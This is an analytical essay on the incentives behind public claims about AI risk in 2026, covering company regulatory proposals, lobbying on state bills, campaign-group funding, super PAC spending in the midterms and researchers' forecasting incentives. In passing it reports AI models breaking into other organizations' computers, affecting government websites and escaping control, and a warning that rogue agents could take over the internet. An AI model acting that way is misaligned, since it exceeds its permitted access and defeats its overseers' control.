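The charge that AI companies want rules in order to shut out rivals became much more common in 2026, when several of them began asking to be slowed down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon do AI research itself and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for the slowdown itself. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

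On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the first part of his essay. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the responses over the next nine hours. Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

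Berkowitz suggests a different motive. Companies that expect regulation anyway may do better by proposing it, since they can then influence the terms. They had reason to expect regulation, because voters disliked data centres, legislators had noticed that cracking down on AI was popular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

David Sacks replied the same night. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March and now chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also rejected a suspension of antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel",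 and an approval process that would replace product liability, both of which he said the companies wanted in return.

The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. The companies' heads agreed that developers should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

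Amodei published his legislative plan on 30 November. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before passing the next limit. Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the new plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

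### Who would pay for the rules

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb and a small developer can't. The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover every developer. If compliance cost each one $20 million a year, for example, it would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than a large company's.

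| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost if developers under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

An exemption removes most of the objection about start-ups, but it leaves the heaviest burden on a company just above the threshold, which may also be the company a giant would most like to hold back. Sacks also complains about the effect on the many small custom models that businesses now use, but this depends on whether the law would cover them. Amodei proposes rules for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, which would normally exclude small custom ones. But some safety advocates worry about small models because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards, so legislators may later face pressure to lower the threshold.

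The 60-to-90-day wait could help or hurt the company that proposed it, depending on who has to wait. If every developer had to wait three months after each new model, a company four months ahead of its nearest rival would keep that lead and no longer have to fear being suddenly overtaken. If only the developer of the world's strongest model had to wait, the lead would shrink to one month. Seeing which version Congress writes into the bill and which one Anthropic lobbies for would help test the capture theory.

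The cartel objection does not depend on small companies. If the largest developers agreed to slow down together, each could spend less on the next model and earn money from the current one for longer. But they have already promised to buy a great deal of computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A slowdown is less attractive to a company that must pay for the chips either way, unless it can use them to serve existing customers.

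The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says Sacks himself has extensive investments in AI and accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. The Project is an advocacy group, but any investor in young AI companies would gain from defeating a rule that burdens those companies.

His dare is still a good test, because a company that slows down alone hurts itself without hurting any rival. Anthropic has partly met it. VandeHei and Allen report that the company pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. It also applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. These are costly statements in the sense defined earlier, though not very costly. Fourteen days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants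 the law to require, and a company might accept a short delay to make its case for the law more convincing.

### What the companies lobbied for

Bills that reached a vote are a harder test of companies' motives than essays. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have regulated the largest developers and spared almost every start-up. If those developers had been warning of catastrophe to get such rules, they should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models instead. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its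 costs, but that it was not certain.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or under European rules. Anthropic had little to lose by supporting the bill, because it already published a safety plan and so compliance would cost it less than its competitors. If this was regulatory capture, though, the competitors it burdened were OpenAI, Meta and Google, which could all afford to comply.

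New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. While the legislature was considering it, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that its fines could put smaller companies at risk, a strange objection from a firm that supposedly wanted that result. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the law after Hochul signed it. However, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had put his own money into a political fund that aimed to defeat the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

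The capture theory best explains companies' support for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it in March 2025. A company that expects Congress to pass weak rules, or none, can ask for national regulation and end up with less regulation than it has now. Curi reports that Bores finds OpenAI's proposals vague and thinks the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI responds that it works with both parties and with state legislatures across the country.

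In 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the draft safety bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 included pre-emption of state rules. A senior Anthropic policy official then withdrew parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes rigorous federal rules. Its critics can reasonably ask who would decide whether those rules were rigorous enough.

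A company may want a law simply so that it knows what the government will do next. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 several executives who had backed Trump's promise to deregulate were calling his case-by-case crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

The lobbying record counts against the idea that AI companies as a group warn of catastrophe to get strict rules, because most of them fought the strictest bill on offer. It fits better with the narrower charge that some companies call for regulation in general, which has no consequences for them until a bill is proposed, but oppose specific bills.

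### Would a plot pay?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all three explanations: advertising, distraction and capture. He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These facts make it unlikely that the companies invented the danger. But they don't explain why a company's press office repeats a warning in a given week, since an executive can believe something for years and bring it up only when it helps.

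Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". People who are frightened of a product may ban it instead of handing it to the company that frightened them, and events in Washington support his view. Legislators and White House advisers told Curi that AI leaders had become a political liability, and Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Anthropic and OpenAI both face a developing investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, and a recent poll found that most Americans think AI is bad for society.

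Invented numbers can illustrate how easily the plan could backfire. Suppose warnings give a company a 20% chance of rules worth $10 billion to it, but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a ban that would cost it $500 billion. The expected result is 0.2 × $10 billion − 0.05 × $500 billion, a loss of $23 billion. The company would expect to gain only if the warnings raised the chance of a ban by less than 0.4 percentage points.

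An executive could have thought the chance was that low in 2023. In May of that year, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models, and the senators received him warmly. A plan that looks foolish in late 2026 may have looked clever then. Companies also make plans that fail, so showing that a plot would be stupid doesn't prove that nobody tried it.

Another reply is that most heads of the biggest technology companies played down the danger for years, when all of them should have been talking about extinction if such talk were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and in the *New Yorker* Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most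 of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about any one company. Amazon and Microsoft had large businesses to protect in 2023, and a message that would have hurt them might have helped a young company with little revenue that was raising money on the promise of AGI. The pattern has also partly broken down since then. Meta's chief AI scientist signed the July statement, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in late November that there was "no path forward without regulation".

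Neither reply shows that warnings bring no benefit. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He may be right, but he also says its reputation helps it recruit, so a sincere warning can still benefit the company. Sacks goes too far the other way when he treats the benefit as proof of a scheme. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). But Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by leaving.

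### What reassurance buys

A hospital is unlikely to buy a model if its maker says nobody can control it. A regulator who believes the product is safe will probably leave it alone. Reassurance can also help in court, because someone who sues over a dangerous product often tries to show that the maker knew of the danger, and a frank public statement makes that easier.

These incentives push a company to warn about future AI in general while reassuring people about the model it sells now. A company that admits a particular failure bears the harm itself, but it shares the harm from a general warning with the rest of the industry, including its rivals.

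For example, Anthropic is the company best known for warning about superintelligence, but Amodei attended the White House meeting on AI safety on 29 September 2026 without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. It says it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews, which is a sensible order, but one official complained to Curi that the company was "hiding the ball".

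OpenAI's record looks worse. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the White House meeting that executives had dismissed safety concerns raised inside OpenAI, months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. If the report is right, OpenAI fits the comparison with tobacco better than any case in the previous section, though the executives may simply not have believed the warnings.

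The government has often rewarded reassurance, so a company that wanted the administration's goodwill had reason to sound reassuring. Basu sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." At its launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

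### What vagueness buys

A company that makes no definite claims can't easily be wrong. The AI Now Institute complains that AI companies keep announcing that AGI is near, though nobody agrees on what it is or how to tell when it has arrived. Investors can take "AGI" to mean enormous profits, while legislators can take it to mean a danger that only a few companies understand. The institute adds that the term gives governments an excuse to do nothing about existing systems while they wait for the next ones.

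Companies can define AGI when money depends on it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could check, though few people would accept it as a definition of intelligence.

A forecast can also be vague when it includes a date. In his September essay, Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Someone could say that whether they thought the chance was 2% or 60%, and they would not be wrong if nothing had happened by the middle of March 2027. The wide forecasts by Ord and Kokotajlo described earlier, by contrast, attach probabilities to the dates. Anyone who collects enough forecasts like Kokotajlo's 27% by the end of 2028 can grade them. A wide range with probabilities is an honest statement of personal uncertainty, while "could be as soon as" leaves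 the listener to guess how likely the speaker thinks the event is.

AI companies are sometimes vague without meaning to mislead. Even researchers with nothing to sell disagree about what AGI means, and an executive may have no probability in mind. The theory of cheap talk also predicts that listeners might not believe an AI company that gave an exact figure for the risk.

Promises are easier to judge than forecasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an AI company's answer about who controls its systems should contain a named person who makes the decision, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. They would accept an admission that nobody has yet stopped anything. Altman's statement in September that "We need to pace the frontier" contains none of these. Anthropic's six-week delay has a number and has already happened. The White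 House accord names the kinds of checks a company should have, but no outsider can force one to carry them out.

### One company, several audiences

A company may want investors, legislators, recruits and courts to come away with different impressions, and Anthropic's position in 2026 shows why.

| Audience | Impression that helps the company | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The product will be immensely valuable | Set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion |
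| Legislators | The danger is real and the company can help write the rules | Drafted a safety bill and proposed a legislative plan |
| Recruits | The company is more careful than its rivals | Publicized its responsible practices |
| Courts | The company hid nothing from the people who bought its shares | Listed existential risk among the dangers to investors |

The first and last rows describe the same document, Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, which leaked in September. Basu reports that it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, so the company's lawyers have good reason to include anything that might go wrong. That could explain the warning, which Serazio might call advertising. The warning is therefore weak evidence of either fear or boasting by Anthropic's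 leaders.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own plans to sell shares. Altman said in September that the company would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay may well have been sincere, but it cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with no other way to raise the money.

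## What do campaign groups and their funders gain from urgency or dispute?

Campaign groups need donors, recruits and votes, and they get them by persuading people that their problem deserves attention. This is true of groups that warn of catastrophe, such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI. It is equally true of groups concerned with the harm AI does now, such as the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch, and of groups that use investors' and executives' money to oppose regulation, such as Leading the Future.

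| Kind of group | Belief that brings in money and recruits | Belief that wins votes | Belief that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of catastrophe | The danger is large, close and preventable | Experts agree about the danger | The warning was a false alarm, or nothing can be done |
| Works on present harms | AI is hurting people now and too few people are dealing with it | The harm is happening near the voter's home | Extinction is the more urgent problem |
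| Opposes regulation | Strict rules are coming and will be expensive | Rules will cost jobs and help China | AI has just caused a serious accident |

### Groups that warn of catastrophe

Donors will probably give to something else if they think AI will almost certainly not cause extinction, or if they think nobody can prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the "if" implies that extinction can still be prevented, which gives donors a reason to contribute. Short timelines can bring in recruits who would otherwise wait a few years, but they can also frighten people into giving up or into dropping useful projects that would take too long.

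The largest funder of this work has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* cites a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is another major donor.

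Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, calls campaigning about AI risk "Panic-as-a-Business" in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She argues that some campaigners sell fear itself, whereas Sam Altman at least uses it to sell a real product. She notes that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million euros of its 4 million euro budget for 2021. Her figures omit a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, which the institute valued at about $665 million. With that much money, the institute has little need to use fear to attract more donations.

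MIRI's early history also counts against the charge that campaign groups raise alarm for money. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI, and changed its purpose after he came to think such AI would be dangerous. Few donors were funding warnings about AI at the time. This history is weaker evidence about the motives of people who joined the field after funding became available.

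Some funders also have a stake in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so they would gain if Anthropic did well. But someone who only wanted those shares to rise would be unlikely to support the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

### When a predicted date passes

A group that warns of catastrophe risks its reputation when it names a date. If it gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, then by its own estimate there is an 80% chance that none will happen by then, and the group will look wrong to anyone who remembers the warning but not the number. If the catastrophe happens and kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the group. The group may also look wrong if its warning leads people to prevent the catastrophe. Many people remember the year-2000 computer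 bug as a false alarm, although programmers spent years fixing it.

*AI 2027* will soon face this problem. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts by the end of 2028, so by his own forecast 2027 will probably pass without such AI, and critics will probably say he was wrong.

Weiss-Blatt asks whether campaigners will ever admit a mistake if no catastrophe comes, and she expects they won't. The question is fair for anyone who has given a date or a probability. Campaigners, like companies, can avoid it by staying vague, but it is more honest to make a demand that doesn't depend on a date. PauseAI, for example, can argue for a pause whether dangerous AI is 3 years away or 15.

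### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence, 22-word warning that gave no date. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the field signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed.

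The signatories did not say how likely extinction is, when or how it might happen, or what anyone should do about it. All ten members of panel B in the first section could have signed, because even someone who puts the risk at 1% may think that is far too high. A newspaper reader who saw the names could easily have assumed they agreed on much more.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told reporters that he had kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. In a longer text, "people might object to small details", he said to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. If each of 30 proposals put off a tenth of the possible signatories, and their objections were independent, only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, would accept the whole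 list. Real objections overlap, so the loss would be smaller but still large.

Leaving out any demand probably mattered even more than keeping it short. More than 1,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, but few came from the leading AI companies, and Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance". The institute's 2025 statement was also very short, but it called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

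A list of signatures can exaggerate agreement because outsiders can't tell how many experts refused to sign or were never asked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described a "historic coalition" that was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but the signatures show only that the signatories thought so. To its credit, the center also told journalists that Meta's leaders had not signed.

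The statement may also have corrected a false impression that hardly anyone was worried, if researchers had been keeping quiet because each thought their own concern was unusual. Hendrycks told Roose that many researchers voiced concern only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The center's launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, openly aimed to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme.

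Meyer suspected that the lack of detail suited company heads, who could make their technology sound powerful without accepting any limit on it. Signing required almost nothing of Altman, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. Hinton had given up his job at Google that month so he could speak more freely, which makes his signature better evidence of sincerity.

### Groups that work on present harms

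AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute compete with the warning groups for grants and for legislators' time. Setting out AlgorithmWatch's position, Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, attracts "outsized resources". They cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

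Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the arithmetic. Someone who counts every future generation can multiply even a 1% chance of extinction into a number larger than any present harm, so discrimination or pollution will always seem less important. They argue that the 1% is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, and that putting it into a formula hides how little anyone knows. Lohn similarly argues that a probability leaves out ignorance. This is a good objection to treating such estimates as measurements, but it doesn't show that the true probability is low. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it would gain if donors and legislators came to think that estimates of extinction risk were worthless.

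Like their colleague Kayser-Bril, they argue that talk of extinction suits the companies' existing business. That claim is hard to reconcile with the companies' opposition to SB 1047.

A group that works on present harms can point to people AI has already hurt, so it never has to wait for a predicted date. It can still exaggerate by presenting its worst cases as typical. If it calls advanced AI speculative, it will look a little more complacent about what comes next each time AI does something experts had thought was far off.

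Campaigning on AI's present harms worked very well with American voters in 2026. Local campaigns against data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against data centres or the technology industry, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Yet Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found that AI ethics groups had spent nothing on the elections. Voters did not need a national campaign to tell them about data centres they could see being built nearby.

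### Groups that oppose regulation

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and federal pre-emption of state laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At the launch, Hashim wrote that it meant to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation."

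A network like this gains most if legislators think they will lose their seats for regulating AI. Its advertisements don't have to persuade voters that AI is safe, and could be about something else. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online advertising campaigns by AI super PACs. One advertisement, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". This method differs from that of the tobacco companies, which publicly asked for more research.

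Voters can also struggle to see who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by *The Intercept*, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

Accidents hurt these groups most. Hashim and Irwin think the network misjudged public opinion and that voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation after AI systems escaped control in several incidents in 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted donating. By October the network had spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and that spending is hard to explain as an attempt to discourage regulation.

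### What the money did in the 2026 midterms

Totals for AI political money in the midterms differ because people count different things. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Gage uses another tracker and gives a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from committees that oppose strict regulation and $44.4 million from committees that support it. The Campaign Legal Center counts donations instead of spending on candidates, and reports in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups.

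| Network | Main donors | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First, which wants stronger safeguards | Anthropic, $40 million | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attack the industry's political influence | AI company employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All the candidates they opposed lost |

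Public First's largest donor is Anthropic, an AI company, so "pro-safety" money is partly industry money too. Anthropic could gain from rules it helped to shape, just as Andreessen and Horowitz could gain from weak rules.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its chosen opponent, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

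Committees also have a reason to exaggerate their power. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, all 74 of its clear or likely favourites won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. A committee can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

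Gage gives the groups on the other side, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, an equally flattering record of eleven wins out of eleven. That counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so only ten candidates lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If the national swing alone gave each of those nine an 80% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. Results in a wave election move together, so the real chance would be higher. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

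Public First's results are the best clue to whether money decided races, because the same network supported candidates of both parties. If its money had been decisive, the Republicans it supported should have done well too, but party seems to have mattered far more than money.

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victories to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but a lifelong Democrat could sincerely give that answer and still have voted as usual.

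Hashim expects legislators to fear the industry's committees less from now on. He edits *Transformer*, whose publisher has received money from funders of AI safety work, so he may welcome that result. White reaches a similar conclusion about the cryptocurrency committees, whose influence in Congress depended largely on looking unbeatable.

### Andrew Ng on the rewards for predicting doom

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published in The Batch for Halloween 2024, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argues that people exaggerate the danger of AI partly because frightening claims are an easy way to get attention and let a company or legislator play the saviour. He also accuses AI companies of using such claims for advertising and regulatory capture, and adds that new rules create customers for anyone selling compliance services.

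Ng also describes how sincere people could drift towards alarm. Someone gives a mild warning, receives praise, and gives a stronger one. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. The mechanism is plausible, and Ng says he has seen it happen, but he names no one and offers no data.

The same mechanism works on people who reassure the public. A researcher who mocks fears of extinction also gets attention and praise, and will find it awkward to change his mind. An investor who says the danger is science fiction may protect the value of his shares, and a lobbyist who says so is paid to. Far more people earn a living by building and selling AI than by warning about it, but most of them have no professional reason to discuss extinction in public, while campaigners do so as part of their job. Counting the people with a motive on each side therefore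 doesn't show which way the public debate leans.

Ng accepts that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about policies on their merits. He encourages people to declare their motives and says his own is strong support for the AI community and open-source software. He does not mention in the letter that he runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, or that he sits on Amazon's board.

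He gives an unnamed backer of SB 1047 as an example of someone who might profit from compliance. Critics had said the same of Hendrycks, who had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools, while his center's political arm was sponsoring the bill. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024 and challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

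## How do careers and scoring shape what researchers and forecasters publish?

Most academics and forecasters who write about AI don't sell it or campaign against it, but they do need grants, jobs and readers. A forecast can help them get these years before anyone can check it. Some of these rewards favour early dates and others favour late ones. Some forecasting contests also reward people for reporting a probability they don't believe.

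### Taylor on near dates and funding

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social pressures made AGI look closer than it was, mainly because a project leader who promises results soon can justify a larger grant. For example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union backed the project with 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

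An ambitious prediction can also raise money for the predictor's rivals. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build AI, which cost the government about $400 million. American companies feared that Japan would overtake them and formed a joint research company, and the Defense Department started its own long programme. The Japanese project missed most of its goals. In 1992 the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to get government money. Taylor saw a similarity to the argument that careful people must build AGI quickly because otherwise DeepMind or China will build it first.

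She was also suspicious of secrecy. One AI organization said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but that it couldn't publish many of its reasons because they might help someone build AGI sooner. That may be true, but it means a donor can't check the forecast. As a compromise, a commenter suggested that the organization publish its full spread of dates and say how much of its reasoning was private.

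Taylor blamed motivated reasoning and did not think most of the people involved were lying, so "scam" was a strange word to choose, and several commenters objected to it. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied that someone could make an equally persuasive case for a bias towards late dates. If so, her examples would exist whichever way the overall bias ran, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor answered that she could not honestly have written the opposite essay.

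One commenter said that predicting a late date for AGI was the respectable view among AI researchers, and linked to public statements by Hinton, LeCun and Bengio that AGI was far away. Another said that a researcher could attract plenty of money by saying that AGI was distant but that ordinary AI would be enormously useful. A third argued that universities and think tanks sell advice, so they gain when a new technology looks both promising and dangerous.

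Taylor's scepticism about AGI timelines has held up poorly. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and treated it as a sign of how far the distortion had spread, though she said she wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that by November 2026 it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI would remain unable to do for long. One commenter returned to Taylor's essay after six years, admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and said the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

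The executives' ten years run until 2029, so they may still prove wrong about AGI itself. Even if Taylor was wrong about the dates, she may have been right about the incentives.

### Reasons for academics to be cautious

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, remembers a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California attended by people from technology companies, academics like himself, and futurists. A futurist asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen, and the question took him aback. After the "AI winters", the funding slumps that Baum described, academics had learned to talk about rigorous results instead of the distant future.

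This caution protects careers as well as the field's funding. A professor who predicts AGI in ten years may look foolish to the colleagues who review her papers and grant applications, but she loses very little by saying nothing. So the public hears less about early dates than it would if researchers shared their private views, or hears about them mostly from people with less to lose.

Conitzer thinks academics are still a little more cautious than others, though AI can already do so much that describing it takes less speculation than it used to. Some of his colleagues now say AI will surpass people at every cognitive task fairly soon, but they carry on with their lives as before.

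Many academics also take money from AI companies. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Jobs also tie academics to industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A student who hopes to join a company, or a professor who wants her students hired there, has a reason not to annoy it.

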